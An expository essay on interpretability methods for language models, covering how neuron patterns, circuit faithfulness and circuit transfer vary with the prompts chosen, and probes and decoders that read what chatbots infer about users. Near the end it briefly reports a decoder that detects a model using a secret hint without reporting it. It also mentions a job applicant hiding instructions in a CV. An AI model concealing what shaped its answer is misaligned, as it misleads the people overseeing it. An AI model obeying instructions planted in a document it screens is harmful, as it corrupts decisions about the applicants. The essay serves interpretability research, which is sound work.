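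The researchers examined 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Anyone using only the Quora questions would have concluded that neuron 221 detects song titles.

Random directions in the activations produced apparent patterns about as often as neurons did. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80 per cent of those for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of sets of sentences chosen at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so that the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each.

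### Circuits that fit the average prompt

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces most of a network's behaviour on a task. Wang and colleagues explained the "Mary and John" task with a circuit of 26 heads, which on average kept 87 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right name. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated this percentage for each prompt and found that it varied enormously, reaching tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. The circuit also did better when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John". Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

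The most extreme scores probably come from dividing by a very small number. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a similar score became very large on prompts where the edit hardly changed the full network's output. If an edit changes the network's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit scores 2,100 per cent, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. This doesn't explain the effect of name order, which also appears when Miller and colleagues average the outputs before dividing.

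Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on whether a verb should be singular or plural. In GPT-2, the sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

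Researchers hoped that networks trained to have few non-zero weights would use a single circuit for all the patterns. Circuits for different patterns did overlap more in sparser networks, but so did circuits for entirely different tasks, so the networks may have been reusing the same components for everything.

Which differences between prompts matter also depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traced the "Mary and John" task one prompt at a time. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia's depended on smaller changes in wording. A test set that varied only the order of the names would make Pythia look more consistent than it is.

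### Running one prompt's circuit on another

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same job, so it is better to test a circuit found on one kind of prompt by running it on another kind than by comparing connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on four tasks in up to three models. They wrote variants of each task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, and counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

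| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. This share also depends on the mix of tasks, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from the questions about boxes. For the other three tasks together, the share is 43 per cent.

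Some of the failures were large. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B was found using questions about the first object in a list. On a scale where 1 would match the full model, it scored 0.93 on questions about the first object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied longer lists and found that the signals a model uses to find an object change with the object's position, which may explain the drop.

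A high score on a varied set of prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, even though a circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all of its connections came from the separate circuits for addition and boxes, so the search had combined two mechanisms.

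### When different circuits do the same thing

The search can also create differences. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears in the input, "A B C" appears again later, and the model should continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Using five Pythia models, they extracted 75 circuits, including three from separate runs for every condition.

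The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated runs with the same kind of token. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the rules.

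Changing token frequency is a milder change than rewriting the sentence, so this result is compatible with the failures Rai and colleagues found, but it weakens the conclusion Wu and colleagues draw from low overlap. Overlap predicted transfer poorly in Rai and colleagues' data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

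Whether the same components are important across prompts also depends on the size of the components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the most important tenth of the components for each prompt, in six tasks and five models. They then measured what share of these were important for at least half of the task's prompts. The median share was 88.6 per cent for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9 per cent for single neurons.

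The first figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the heads and blocks were largely the same for every task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A circuit of large components can therefore look stable across prompts because it contains little information about any of them. The method used to find a circuit also affected the result more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

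### Sampling what people really ask

If results depend this much on the prompts, one remedy is to use prompts that people really write. A random sample of a chatbot's conversations roughly reflects how common each kind is, but it will usually miss rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the case that matters, a sample of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A sample of about 300,000 is needed for a 95 per cent chance of including it.

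Few researchers can draw such a sample anyway, because the conversations are private. They can use the summaries that companies publish. Anthropic's Clio study from 2024 used language models to sort a million conversations with Claude by topic, and more than 10 per cent were about building websites and apps. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in 2025 by researchers at OpenAI and their academic colleagues, put programming at 4.2 per cent of messages. If a factor had an effect of 0.30 on programming and 0.02 on everything else, its average effect would be at least 0.048 for Claude and 0.032 for ChatGPT. (The comparison is rough, since one study counts conversations and the other counts messages.)

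These summaries go out of date. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent in about a year. The summaries are also incomplete, because the ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts and Clio protects privacy by dropping topics that too few people raise. Both studies sort conversations mainly by purpose, but an effect may depend more on the prompt's length, its language, or a document the user pasted in.

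When some sessions are long agent runs, the share of inputs an interpretation covers depends on whether we count sessions or calls. Suppose one session in 100 is an agent that calls the model 1,000 times, and each of the other 99 is a chat with five calls. Agents then account for 1 per cent of sessions but 67 per cent of calls. The calls within a run also depend on one another. If an edit to the first prompt makes the agent open a different file, every later prompt changes too, so we may learn little about the effect on the run from the effect on a single call.

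### Other ways to choose the prompts

Reporting effects by type of task avoids a misleading average, but researchers have to choose the types, and each estimate uses fewer prompts. Dividing 1,000 prompts equally among ten types makes the random error in each estimate about three times as large as in an estimate from the whole set.

Rai and colleagues suggest using the network itself to help choose which prompts a circuit should cover. For each prompt, they estimate how important every connection is. They then group prompts with similar estimates, which requires no labels, and look for one circuit per group. They treat the groups only as hypotheses and check whether each group's circuit does worse on the other groups. This check is essential because Bayat Makou and colleagues' results show that circuits can differ for no important reason. Wu and colleagues go further and propose defining a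 task as the set of prompts for which the network uses the same circuit. Under that definition, a circuit could never fail on another version of its task, because that version would count as a different task.

Another option is to search for the prompts on which an explanation does worst, which can find failures that random sampling would miss. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found harmless inputs on which the explanation of the "Mary and John" task systematically fails. The search needs a sensible measure, though, because a ratio like the one Miller and colleagues studied would mostly lead it to prompts on which the network hardly responds. The search may also return strings that no user would type, and if it finds no failures, it may have missed the prompts that cause them.

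Limiting the claim to one deployment makes it less ambitious but often more useful. A company that screens job applications with one model and one fixed prompt has records of its inputs and knows what they look like. It can measure how an applicant's name affects the model's output on those applications, and repeat the measurement every month. This comes closest to the fixed distribution that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires. The result is little evidence about how the same model behaves in another company's software, and it can become wrong when the job advertisement changes or an applicant hides instructions in a CV. The company can detect a changed advertisement from its own records, but nobody can detect such changes across every use of a general model.

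### Root causes and average effects

tailcalled's answer to the problem is to classify root causes instead of looking for a small fixed set of mediators. Unlike an average effect, a root cause belongs to a particular outcome, and is one of the few things large enough to account for it.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a cough with a horror story. In this invented example, its tendency to do so is the sum of three contributions: 0.1 from the question's informal tone, 0.2 from the question's length, and 6.0 from the model mistaking the user for a novelist. The mistake accounts for 95 per cent of the total. But if it occurs in only one chat in 10,000, its average contribution across all chats is 0.0006. Informal tone, if present in every chat, contributes 0.1 on average and looks more than a hundred times as important.

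According to tailcalled, this is a general weakness of statistical estimates, which favour common causes over important ones. The cause may also be missing from the list of factors, perhaps because it combines several of them or because something outside the system changed many of them together. tailcalled suggests looking for whatever was most extreme in the case, or working backwards from the outcome through only the parts that affected it. Both approaches need detailed records of the whole case, not just a small random sample.

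This avoids part of the difficulty, because the input is the chat that went wrong and nobody has to choose a representative one. However, deciding whether something is extreme requires comparing it with what is normal. A strong sign that the user is a novelist is unusual in a question about a cough but ordinary on a website for writers. A classification of root causes also needs a collection of failures, and it will cover only the kinds that somebody noticed and reported. The choice of inputs therefore still matters, but less, since a rare cause needs to appear only once to be included.

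### What a chatbot infers about its user

The kind of user was tailcalled's own example of a root cause, and there is good evidence that chatbots represent it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to read a user's age, gender, education, and socioeconomic status. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) to the end of a conversation and read the activations at the last token. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on held-out conversations.

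The researchers then changed what the model had inferred about the user. For each attribute, they chose 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice. As it wrote, they pushed the activations in ten layers along a direction for one kind of user the first time and for the opposite kind the second time. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

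An attribute like wealth can appear anywhere in a conversation and in many forms. Contrary to tailcalled's predictions, one direction per layer at the last token was still enough to change the answers. This also makes tailcalled's distinction between root causes and fixed mediators less clear, because the direction for socioeconomic status is a fixed mediator for a root cause.

Language models wrote all the training conversations and were instructed to make each one reflect the user's attribute. Real users may give much weaker clues. The researchers first included non-binary users but removed the category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A classification of users built this way inherits the gaps and stereotypes of the models that wrote the examples. The researchers also tried their dashboard, which displays the inferred attributes during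 a chat, on 19 real people, but 16 were students or researchers.

A probe might also respond to words rather than to the person. Viegas (2024), who worked on the dashboard, raised this question in a talk with the example "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which the probe classifies as coming from a wealthy user. A minimal pair would help answer it, with "I park Rolls-Royces at a hotel" as the second sentence. Its writer names the same car but probably isn't rich. If the probe classifies both writers as wealthy, it is mostly responding to the car's name.

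Later work comes closer to the debugging tool that tailcalled imagined. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder that reads a model's activations and reports what the model has inferred about its user. One of their concerns is that a chatbot might infer that someone is paranoid and then reinforce the person's fears. The decoder did better than asking the model directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internals. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses data from that work to train a decoder that works from a short list of active concepts. This decoder also detects when a model has used a secret hint without reporting it.

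Success in new contexts and after interventions is better evidence for an interpretation than accuracy on one set of conversations, but the classification still leaves out many root causes. For example, an agent may spend hours reading error messages and web pages after a single sentence from its user. If it then does something strange, the cause is more likely to be in that material than in any belief about the user.

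Even in an ordinary chat, finding that a chatbot has an odd representation of the user doesn't show that this caused an odd reply. For example, the chatbot may represent the user as a novelist but tell a horror story because of a phrase in the question. An engineer can test this by changing the representation in that one chat, keeping the text the same, and running the model again. If the model still tells the horror story, the representation alone doesn't explain it.
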